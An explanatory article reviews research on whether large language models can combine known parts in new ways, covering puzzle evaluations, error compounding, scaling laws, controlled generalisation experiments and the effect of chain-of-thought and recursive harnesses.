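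In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

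Claude was almost perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at around eight. Beyond some size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle. Just before that point, the models began to write less reasoning, though they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

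Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, made three main objections.

- Long solutions run into limits on output. Some models stopped early and explained that they wanted to avoid making the answer too long.
- In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving it.
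- When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in most of a small number of trials.

The objection about River Crossing is decisive for the impossible puzzles, but it doesn't explain why Claude failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The objection about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens (chunks of text) per move, a solution for about 12 disks fits within the limit of 64,000 tokens, and he accepts that the models start failing with far fewer disks. He suggests that they misjudge how much room they have. The programs show that the models can produce the general method, but the models may have recalled it, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

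Two later studies tested the length objection. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No model reached the limit, so it was not the main problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still had trouble at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They often made only legal moves but moved disks back and forth without solving the puzzle.

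Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also repeated the River Crossing test with only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, even though the solution can take up to 200 moves, so a long solution is not enough to make a model fail. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

### Do small errors always add up?

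Some researchers argue that these models will fail at long tasks however they are trained. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n steps right with probability p^n. A model with 99% accuracy per step therefore has only about a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right. Lawsen applies the formula to a text of 10,000 tokens, which would be flawless only 37% of the time even with 99.99% accuracy per token.

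The calculation is right, but errors are rarely independent. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors across 1,000 tasks of 100 steps each, so it gets 99% of the steps right. If the errors fall at random, the model completes about 37% of the tasks correctly. If the same 1,000 errors all fall in 100 difficult tasks, ten in each, it completes 90% correctly.

Checking each step before going on also changes the result. Suppose the model catches nine out of ten of its errors and redoes those steps with its usual 99% accuracy. It misses errors in 0.1% of steps and gets another 0.009% wrong twice. Its accuracy per step is then about 99.89%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%.

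Dziri and colleagues allow for a model correcting its earlier mistakes in one of their proofs. Let ε be the chance that a step introduces an error, and c the chance that a step repairs an earlier one. If s is the probability that the work is correct after one step, the probability after the next step is (1 − ε)s + c(1 − s). As the number of steps grows, this probability approaches c/(c + ε), which is zero if c is zero and 90% if ε = 1% and c = 9%.

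Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny because a model in their set-up recovers only by luck, when a wrong input happens to give the right output. This assumption is reasonable for a model that never checks its work, but not for one that rereads it or runs a test, unless the model repeats its mistakes when checking.

Compounding doesn't fully explain the Tower of Hanoi results either. If Claude solved 98% of the five-disk puzzles, it should solve about 85% of the eight-disk ones at the same error rate per move. But almost all the solutions it considered in its reasoning for eight or more disks were wrong. It must have made more errors per move on larger puzzles, perhaps because it lost track of where it was in the method.

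### What models represent and what they can state

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, asked 12 older open models about two-word phrases. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Larger models and those with extra training in following instructions often did no better, and some did much worse. Yet a simple classifier could predict the right answers from the models' internal states better than chance.

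A model doesn't necessarily use the information that can be read from it, as Dhar and colleagues accept. The low scores are also hard to interpret. On the elephant test, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33. If half the right answers were "yes", a model would get that score by giving the same answer to every question, which wouldn't show whether it can combine an adjective with a noun.

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, asked models to state the rule instead of applying it. Each example pairs a string of four letters with a 4 × 4 grid. Each letter has two possible values and controls four squares. The model is given all 16 examples and must write a program that reproduces them. A program that treats the letters separately needs eight entries, each linking one letter to four squares. A program that lists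 the examples needs 16 entries, each linking a whole string to a whole grid. The score is 100 for a correct program that treats the letters separately, and 0 for a program that lists the examples or is mostly wrong.

| Squares that each letter controls | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A row | 95.7 | 84.7 | 0 |
| A 2 × 2 block | 57.1 | 47.6 | 0 |
| A column | 27.3 | 14.7 | 0 |
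| Four random squares | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0 |

The parts combine the same way in all four cases, but the models found the rule mainly when the squares for each letter were next to each other in the text. A model with a general ability to separate the parts would be less sensitive to the layout.

Xu and colleagues also tested a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on both applying and stating the rule. It saw eight of the examples and had to draw the grids for strings it had not seen. With blocks it got 86.7% of them right, but its programs scored only 1.9. It wrote correct programs every time when the rule was in the prompt, so programming wasn't the difficulty. The results suggest that a model can often extend a pattern without being able to state it, as people do with the grammar of their own language. But a low program score doesn't prove that the model missed the pattern, since a list of 16 examples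 is a good program for a task with only 16 cases.

### Which explanation fits?

Researchers can separate the three explanations by repeating a test and by changing it.

| Explanation | Same test, many attempts | Corrected or reworded test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Almost always wrong | Still wrong |
| Unreliable ability | Sometimes right | Sometimes right |
| Flawed test | Marked wrong each time | Mostly right |

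River Crossing with six or more pairs was a flawed test. The failures on questions with irrelevant clauses mostly came from an unreliable ability, at least in Llama 3.3. GPT-3 seems to lack the ability to multiply longer numbers, since neither millions of examples nor written working helped.

Repeating a long task many times tells researchers little about a model's ability. A model that makes 1% of its moves wrongly would solve the ten-disk puzzle about once in 29,000 attempts, so its results would look the same as those of a model that has no method for solving it. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't help if one wrong move still counts as failing the whole puzzle. A better test would start the model from many different positions and mark single moves. If it gets nearly all of them right wherever it starts, it has the ability and loses accuracy over long runs. If it fails at one kind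 of position, it is missing something specific. Willkomm and colleagues ran a similar check on Lake and Baroni's type of network and found that it could do each step of a chain but never the whole chain.

Test results are harder to interpret when the training data are secret, because a right answer may come from memory. Publishing a test makes the problem worse, because later models can train on the test and on discussions of it. A high score by a 2026 model on the kiwi question would therefore be weak evidence that irrelevant details no longer mislead it.

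A wrong answer is also hard to interpret without knowing what the model was trained on. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, but they can't check this. If the model has seen few examples of the parts, its failure is weak evidence about whether it can combine parts it knows well.

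Researchers can directly check whether a failed combination and each of its parts appear in the training data of models such as OLMo 2, because that data is public, but these models are weaker than the leading ones. The companies that build the leading models could search their own training data in the same way and publish the counts without releasing the data.

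## Can scale alone close the gap?

Larger Llama 3 models answered more two-fact questions correctly, but the improvement eventually stopped. People who think scale alone is enough expect failures on new combinations to keep getting rarer until they no longer matter. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give this view some support, but the outcome depends heavily on which combinations the extra data contains.

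### The bitter lesson and the scaling laws

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the historical argument for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods that can use increasing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton says that building in knowledge always helps at first but later holds progress back. He warns against building in simple ideas about objects or symmetries, and the warning presumably also applies to hand-written rules for combining symbols.

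Rich Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" is about search and learning in general, so it doesn't imply that today's networks will succeed just by getting bigger. He also accepts that modern vision networks have a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same weights across the whole image. A small change that lets a network reuse what it has learned, such as running its layers twice, seems compatible with his lesson.

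The evidence that growth brings steady gains comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. For a model with N parameters and plenty of training text, they found that

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

For Kaplan and colleagues' largest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.3. A model would have this loss if it always gave the right token a probability of 10%. Guessing at random among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. The formula is a power law, so multiplying N by a given number always lowers the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the number of parameters, for example, lowers the loss by 5%. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of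 training text and computation, each of which holds when nothing else limits the model.

| What grows | Effect of a tenfold increase on loss | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | × 0.84 | about 9,000 times |
| Training text | × 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
| Computation, used as efficiently as possible | × 0.89 | about 1 million times |

The progress is predictable but takes a lot of computation. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it slowing in the range they tested, though they note that the loss must eventually flatten out. A transformer's proportions, such as its depth and width, made little difference. Other researchers have since revised the advice on how to divide computation between parameters and data. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why the loss follows a power law.

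Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on text that differed from the training data, such as books and Wikipedia. The loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell at about the same rate. This is encouraging, but rare combinations have little effect on an average over ordinary text, so a model could improve at everything common and still fail on most of them.

### Why better prediction might require reusable parts

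The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that a low enough loss would require real understanding. He wrote it after OpenAI released GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and could learn new tasks from examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train larger networks for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge, as the easiest way to do well on all the data. He contrasts this with a weaker hypothesis, that AGI will need both large networks and several algorithms that have yet to be invented.

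Gwern describes what a model has to learn as its loss falls, measured in bits per character of text. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning words brings it to 3 or 4. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2. By his estimate, people achieve about 0.7, and a model can close the remaining gap only by getting harder things right, such as who is still alive in a story or what happens to ice cream in a freezer.

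Memorisation helps early in training but eventually requires too much storage. A table of sums for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, while adding column by column requires only 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. Gwern expects a network to memorise a few sums at first and switch to the general method once its data contains too many to store. Wang and colleagues' small networks did something similar when they grokked two-step questions.

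But a network that saves space only has to find a compact solution for the training data. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found was compact, and it still failed on facts that had never served as the second step. The pressure to generalise is also weak where combinations are rare. Gwern calculates that a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random in a sentence about Janelle, instead of always getting it right, raises its loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Correcting a kind of mistake that is both small and rare barely changes the loss, so it may be among the last things that scale fixes. Gwern himself lists similar reasons for doubt, including that the necessary text might not exist, or that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

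Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal gave a mathematical version of the argument in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They assume that understanding a passage takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list, and that a model's excess loss (the part that isn't due to text being unpredictable) reflects how often it misunderstands passages. Because the skills mix at random, a model that misunderstands few passages can't be bad at many skills, or at many combinations of them. Under later scaling laws, making the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss. Arora and Goyal conclude that the larger model should be able to combine twice as many skills equally well.

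A simplified calculation shows why. If a model applies each skill correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a task that needs five skills correctly about 90% of the time. If its accuracy on each skill rises to 99%, it will have the same success rate on tasks that need ten skills. Most of the skill combinations would have to be new to the model, because 1,000 skills can form about 8 trillion sets of five, while 10 trillion tokens of training text make only about 100 billion passages of 100 tokens.

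The argument takes the scaling laws as given, so it doesn't explain how a network learns to combine skills. It also depends on the skills mixing at random. In real text, legal reasoning appears with contracts far more often than with nursery rhymes. If training text systematically leaves out some type of combination, a model's average loss can fall without the model improving on that type.

### An experiment in which scale was enough

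Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested the idea on tasks whose parts they controlled. They trained a multilayer perceptron, the simplest standard network, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next.

Each task turns 16 numbers into 16 other numbers. A program starts with M modules, each a grid of weights. To create a task, it selects up to K modules, scales each by a factor between 0.5 and 1, and adds them together. The sum gives the weights of a small network that performs the task. The learner receives the 16 input numbers and a description of the task, and has to predict the output. Redhardt and colleagues repeated the experiment in a grid world, where each task combined several preferences and the learner had to choose the best moves.

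The experiments varied the number of modules, the number of modules per task, the share of tasks held out (from 12.5% to 99%) and the size of the learner. A score of 1 was perfect, and a score of 0 was no better than always guessing the average. Scores on held-out tasks rose with the number of training tasks. The number of training tasks needed for a score above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough data, larger networks also did better, although they had more capacity to memorise. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than multilayer perceptrons.

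Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a fairly small network can perform all the tasks. For a given accuracy, the number of units it needs grows in proportion to the number of modules. Going from 16 modules to 32 therefore requires at most roughly twice as many units, while the number of ways to choose three modules rises from 560 to 4,960.

The proof describes how to build such a network. The network first adds up the chosen modules, weighted by their strengths, which a layer can do directly. It then has to multiply the resulting weights by the input numbers. It can't multiply exactly, so it uses the identity ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4 to replace multiplication with squaring, and approximates the squaring curve with short straight lines. Fifty lines are enough to square any number between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0001, however many modules there are.

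This shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it. Redhardt and colleagues leave that question open, though training did find good solutions in their experiments. They suggest that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that memorising becomes far more complex than generalising as the number of tasks grows.

Redhardt and colleagues tested whether the networks had separated the parts of a task by trying to read the modules and their strengths from the activity of the hidden units. They used a linear decoder, which can only take weighted sums of that activity. The table gives results for 16 modules combined up to three at a time, with four ways of describing the task. All the scores use the same scale, on which a negative number means the decoder did worse than guessing the average.

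| Description of the task | Parts readable from the description | Parts readable from hidden activity | Score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of module strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| List scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last row, the decoder could recover the modules from the network's hidden activity but not from the examples themselves, so the network had inferred them. In networks that generalised badly, this information faded in the deeper layers even when the description listed the modules. Four image generators showed a looser version of this pattern. When asked for scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes, they were more often correct on the kinds of scene whose parts were easier to decode from their activity.

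Redhardt and colleagues' results weaken the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to handle new combinations. They also bear on structural systematicity, because information about the parts of each task could be read from the successful networks. But the networks may not use that information, and the modules in these tasks combine in an unusually simple way.

### Which combinations are in the training data?

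If there are 20 modules and every task uses three of them, there are 1,140 possible tasks. Seven well-chosen tasks are enough to include every module, and 67 are enough to include every pair. A much larger training set can still be worse if its tasks are poorly chosen.

| Training tasks | Number | Tasks with each module | Pairs shown, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 240 | about 36 | about 187 |
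| All those without module 20 | 969 | 153, but none for module 20 | 171 |
| Modules 1–10 and 11–20 never mixed | 240 | 36 | 90 |

The second training set contains 85% of all tasks but gives no information about module 20. The third has as many tasks as the first and includes each module about as often, but it gives no information about how the two groups relate. Similarly, someone who knows the exchange rates among European currencies and among Asian currencies can't convert euros to yen without at least one rate that links the two groups.

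Redhardt and colleagues tried versions of these training sets with 16 modules. Networks generalised poorly when one module was missing or when two groups of modules never mixed. For the separated groups, Redhardt and colleagues proved that no learner can be sure of generalising, because different sets of modules can produce identical training data. Scores fell noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were much more common than the rest. Connections between groups may also explain part of Moisio and colleagues' result with COGS, in which new phrases helped more when they appeared in both subjects and objects.

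Research on images points to the same conclusion. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data separately from the variety of concepts and combinations in it. They found that variety, rather than the amount of data alone, drove generalisation.

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. It always trained on a third of the possible commands. With 180 possible commands, it succeeded on 85.1% of the ones it hadn't trained on, but with 48 it succeeded on only 29%. The smaller vocabulary also meant fewer training commands (16 instead of 60), so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of a more varied vocabulary from the effect of more training commands.

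### New sequences that do old things

Even good coverage can give a misleading picture. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply chains of functions to six-letter strings. One function keeps only the vowels, another returns the most common letter, and a third sorts the letters alphabetically. The transformers had to give the final output without writing out the steps.

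Two different chains of operations can give the same answer. For "banana", keeping the vowels and finding the most common letter gives "a" in either order. For "pepper", keeping the vowels first gives "e", but finding the most common letter first gives nothing, because that letter is "p". A network trained on one of these chains can therefore get many answers right on the other without combining anything. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence.

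They grouped chains that gave the same output for at least a certain share of 1,000 random strings. They then compared tests in which every group had appeared in training with tests in which none had.

| Share of matching outputs that made two chains equivalent | Accuracy with no groups shared | Accuracy with all groups shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

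The first row is the strictest test, because it separates even chains that rarely agree. Accuracy there falls from 70% to 4% when the test chains do something new. A researcher who removed only near-perfect duplicates, as in the last row, would see 84% accuracy and wrongly conclude that the network generalises well to chains it had never seen in any form.

Pruthi and colleagues also used functions that replace each letter according to a random table, so two chains are very unlikely to be equivalent. On held-out chains of these functions, the networks that answered directly scored exactly 0% at every length from two to six. Networks that learned to write out intermediate results scored nearly 100% on chains of the length they had trained on. Both kinds of network did worse the more the functions' positions in the test chains differed from those in training.

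Composition equivalence probably doesn't explain Redhardt and colleagues' success, because their definition requires every combination to produce a different task. A more likely explanation for the contrast is that their modules add together in a single step, while Pruthi and colleagues' functions run one after another. To answer a chain directly, a network needs each function to be available at every stage. Facts held out of two-step questions posed the same difficulty. Pruthi and colleagues used only six functions, so a much larger set might help, but the failure extended to chains of six, of which there are at least 720.

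Pruthi and colleagues found signs of the same effect when they trained a pretrained model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to predict the output of computer programs. The model improved substantially on new programs when its training included other programs that did the same job, but only slightly otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings made little difference. They don't claim that equivalence is the only cause, since real programs differ in many ways that they couldn't control.

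### Practising skills separately or together

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is now another way to use more computation, and its effect also depends on the choice of tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared practice on single skills with practice on chains of skills. In a single-skill problem, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a chained problem, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 of that result and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

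They trained several models, mainly Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested them on lengths up to 30. The models could reason in writing but were rewarded only for a correct final answer. Practice on single skills often improved those skills but did little for chains. Practice on chains greatly improved performance on chains, and it helped the single skills about as much as practising them directly. The difference was largest in problems where the model had to work on several branches and then merge the results. On these problems, the accuracy of the model trained on single skills quickly fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

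He and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on how often a model fails at a chain:

chance of failure ≤ C × (error rate on single skills)

C measures how well the single-skill training covers the situations that arise within a chain, with lower values meaning better coverage. For a chain of T steps, C is at least T, and it equals T when coverage is perfect. If the error rate is 1% and coverage is perfect, a 20-step chain can therefore fail at most 20% of the time. If some situation is five times as common in these chains as in the training, C is at least 100, and the limit rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Conversely, a model that reliably completes chains must be good at the first step, which is a single-skill problem.

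The result doesn't show that practice on single skills would fail at every scale. He and colleagues trained each model for only 30 updates, or 19,200 attempts in all, and 4 billion parameters is small for a language model. In a separate experiment that they cite, reinforcement learning taught a model to nest functions it had already learned. But even practice on chains gave only modest gains on tasks that required a skill the model hadn't practised, such as sorting points in two dimensions instead of one.

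A small test with practical tasks showed the same difference. A model trained on 300 requests that each needed one call to a software tool did not do well on requests that needed several. Training on 300 requests that each needed several calls worked well for both kinds of request. A company that wants a model to carry out long projects may therefore need to train it on whole projects, which are harder to produce and mark than short exercises.

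### Rare concepts and the cost of data

Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues raised a more general objection to scale in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in five sets of captioned images, and tested 34 models that recognise or generate images. To improve by a constant amount on a concept, the models needed exponentially more examples of it. Suppose that 100 examples of a bird species give 40% accuracy and that each tenfold increase adds ten percentage points. Reaching 80% would then take a million examples. Most concepts are rare, so there may not be enough pictures of many of them.

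Marcus considered this decisive, and wrote that scaling would never lead to AGI. The result does count against trying to learn every rare concept by collecting more images. But the study mostly measured how well models knew individual concepts, not how well they combined them. The result is closer to Redhardt and colleagues' finding that rare modules cause problems. The study also covered image models from 2024 and earlier. And the scaling laws had always implied that steady gains require multiplying the data, so supporters of scale had already accepted that requirement.

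Their best reply is that real data may cover the combinations that matter. People write most about the things they most often need to do, so the combinations missing from the training data may be ones that hardly anyone needs. Redhardt and colleagues' results strengthen this reply, because a network may handle a useful combination that is missing from its training data if the parts appear there often enough and in enough other combinations. Companies can also produce examples of rare combinations, particularly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

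The reply works better for single questions than for long projects. Suppose the training data covers 95% of the tasks that come up at work. A project of 20 independently chosen tasks then has a 64% chance of including at least one that the data doesn't cover. Nobody outside the companies can check the real figure. Redhardt and colleagues point out that researchers don't know what process generates real-world data, so they can't say which real training sets meet the conditions that worked in the laboratory.

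### What counts as scale alone?

"Scale" can mean larger networks, more examples or more varied examples, and the evidence differs for each. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study of language models that translated sentences into a formal notation. After further training on the task, larger models generally did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Larger models did improve when they learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller models with further training still beat them. More data has helped more consistently. *-CFQ* found that new combinations remained difficult at every size of training set, but adding examples kept reducing the errors.

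More varied data has the strongest support, but it is harder to describe as scale alone. If a company adds text without selecting it, and the text happens to be varied, that is scale alone. If its engineers identify the combinations a model lacks and write problems to supply them, they are adding knowledge about how tasks break into parts, through the data instead of the network. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* likewise accepts that scale matters but argues that training that rewards the right behaviour also contributes.

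The network's design still affects how many examples it needs. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that an ordinary network tends to need more examples as the number of independent features in a task grows. In controlled tests, a network divided into modules that match the task's parts can learn from a constant number of examples. However, someone has to know or discover what those parts are, and for most real work they are unknown.

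Experiments have so far shown that an ordinary network can learn to handle new combinations through scale alone when the parts combine in one step and each part appears often and alongside parts from every group. They have not shown this for chains in which each step depends on the previous one and the network has to answer immediately. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, letting a network write out the steps made far more difference than quadrupling its layers.

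## What changes when a model writes out steps, runs code and keeps notes?

Pruthi and colleagues' small transformers could solve new chains of random letter substitutions only when they wrote out the intermediate results. Most current AI systems can do this too, and the software around the model also lets them run programs and store notes. Researchers can prove part of why this helps, but they disagree about whether such a system's success should count as a success for neural networks.

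### What one pass can't combine

Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people and the professions of n people, then asks for the profession of John's mother. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved that a single transformer layer can't answer such questions reliably if the lists are long enough.

Their proof imagines three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen matters, so she has to describe her whole list. With n people and n possible professions, there are n^n possible lists, so her message needs n × log₂ n bits, or about 10,000 bits for 1,000 people.

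An attention layer is in the same position. It processes all the words at once, so it can't find Helen in the first list and then use her name to search the second. Any information it uses from the second list has to fit into a summary of fixed size. If the layer has H attention heads that each output d numbers of p bits, the summary holds H × (d + 1) × p bits. With 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, that is 12,480 bits, enough for at most about 1,200 people. With 2,500 people and random lists, the layer would get at least 18% of questions wrong.

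A second layer removes this limit, because it can look up Helen after the first layer has found her. Chen, Peng and Wu proved in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) that the problem returns with longer chains. For any number of layers L, there is a task with L dependent lookups that an L-layer transformer can do only if it is very large, but that is easy with one more layer.

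Writing out steps also removes the limit. Once the model has written "John's mother is Helen", the name is in the text, and the next pass only has to look up Helen. Chen and colleagues show that even a one-layer transformer can do L dependent lookups if it writes L steps. Writing should also help with facts stored in a model's weights. Wang and colleagues' network couldn't use a set-aside fact as the second step of a question, because the fact was stored only in its lower layers. A written intermediate answer re-enters the network at the first layer, so it passes through the lower layers where the fact is stored.

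### How much writing is enough?

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of steps it writes.

| Steps for an input of n words | Steps if n = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Can't track every system that changes state by fixed rules, such as five cups that someone keeps swapping |
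| About log n | about 10 | Little more |
| About n | about 1,000 | Can track any such system with a fixed number of states |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² | 1 million | Can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of n |

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for arithmetic. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't evaluate arbitrarily long expressions in one pass unless its size grows faster than any power of their length. But a five-layer transformer of constant size can do it by simplifying the expression one operation at a time and writing down what is left. Each written step sends the result through all five layers again, so the computation gets deeper as the text gets longer. In their experiments, small transformers that had to answer directly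 mostly scored below 60%, while those trained on step-by-step solutions learned the tasks and did well on longer inputs.

The impossibility results in both papers rely on conjectures in complexity theory that most experts believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that the precision of a network's numbers grows slowly with the length of the text, and their positive results use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. Chen and colleagues need no unproven conjecture, but their limit applies only to enormous inputs. For a two-layer transformer with the 12 heads described above, the prompt must be longer than 10^1,000 tokens.

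The theorems therefore don't predict a particular model's score. An impossibility result means that errors must appear at some length, but that length may be far beyond any test. A positive result means that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. GPT-3 failed to multiply longer numbers even after Dziri and colleagues trained it on written working. The theorems also don't distinguish new combinations from practised ones. They show that some failures on new combinations happen because the model can't do enough steps in a row, so it would fail on familiar combinations too unless it had memorised the answers.

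*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory by letting models write a chain of thought and then erasing it before they answered. In one task, small transformers had to combine up to 128 successive rearrangements of five objects. They were right at every length with the chain, but without it they did no better than guessing among the 60 possible answers. On mathematics tests, the scores of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters fell by 52 to 82 percentage points when their chains were erased.

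The mathematics result is harder to interpret because a finished chain of thought usually contains the answer. When He and colleagues kept only the first part of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. This shows that the models worked out the answers in the chain, but not that they needed a chain to solve the problems.

None of these theorems requires the intermediate steps to be in words or symbols. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a transformer that runs its layers repeatedly can do whatever a chain of thought with the same number of steps can do, except for steps that rely on chance. According to the theory, the benefit comes from computing for longer. Kohli and colleagues' looped network fits this view because it combined set-aside facts without writing anything down.

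### Breaking up a command

A model also has to divide the problem into suitable steps. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had the model do this in two stages. It first lists simpler problems that lead up to the one it has to solve, then solves them in order, with its earlier answers added to the prompt each time. The steps for the SCAN command "look around right thrice and walk twice" are as follows.

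| Sub-command | Answer | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| look right | TURN_RIGHT LOOK | 2 |
| look around right | the answer above, four times | 8 |
| look around right thrice | the answer above, three times | 24 |
| walk twice | WALK WALK | 2 |
| the whole command | the last two answers joined | 26 |

The whole answer has 26 actions, so it belongs to SCAN's length test, where training answers have at most 22. Lake and Baroni's best network scored 20.8% on that test. A version of GPT-3 designed for code scored 99.7% with the two-stage method, using eight examples of how to break up a command and 14 of how to translate one. It scored 16.2% with an ordinary chain of thought and the same 14 translation examples, so writing out steps was of little use here until the prompt also showed how to break up a command.

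Zhou and colleagues supplied much of what the test was meant to measure. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80% of the commands in the length test contain a phrase like "look around right thrice", which never occurs in the training set. One of Zhou and colleagues' eight examples of breaking up a command was "look around right thrice and walk". They also chose the 14 translation examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command. The result shows that a language model can reliably apply rules it has been shown, but gives little evidence of whether it could have found them.

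SCAN is also unusually easy to divide, because "walk twice" means WALK WALK wherever it appears. In CFQ, the same phrase can need a different translation in a different question. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) dealt with this in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* by having the model work out each sentence's grammar in stages, and by selecting examples that matched its parts. They reached 95% on CFQ and 99.2% on COGS, but had to write a separate set of prompts for each test. More recent models need less of this help. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) suggests that models with about 70 billion parameters can often produce usable breakdowns themselves, though weaker models are less dependable.

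### A harness that learns to divide the work

In November 2026, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab at MIT reported in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* what happens when a model is trained by reinforcement learning to divide up its input. They used a harness called a recursive language model. An ordinary harness adds everything that happens to one growing transcript, which the model has to reread at every step. The recursive harness instead stores the input as a Python variable. The main copy of the model writes programs that cut the input into pieces and send them to fresh copies of the model. The main copy sees only what these programs print.

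To count how many of several thousand questions ask about a place, a model can write a program that splits the list into pieces, has a fresh copy of the model label the questions in each piece, and adds up the results. If the list becomes eight times as long, the same program makes eight times as many calls. The whole task is longer than anything in training, but each copy still gets an amount of text similar to what the model was trained on.

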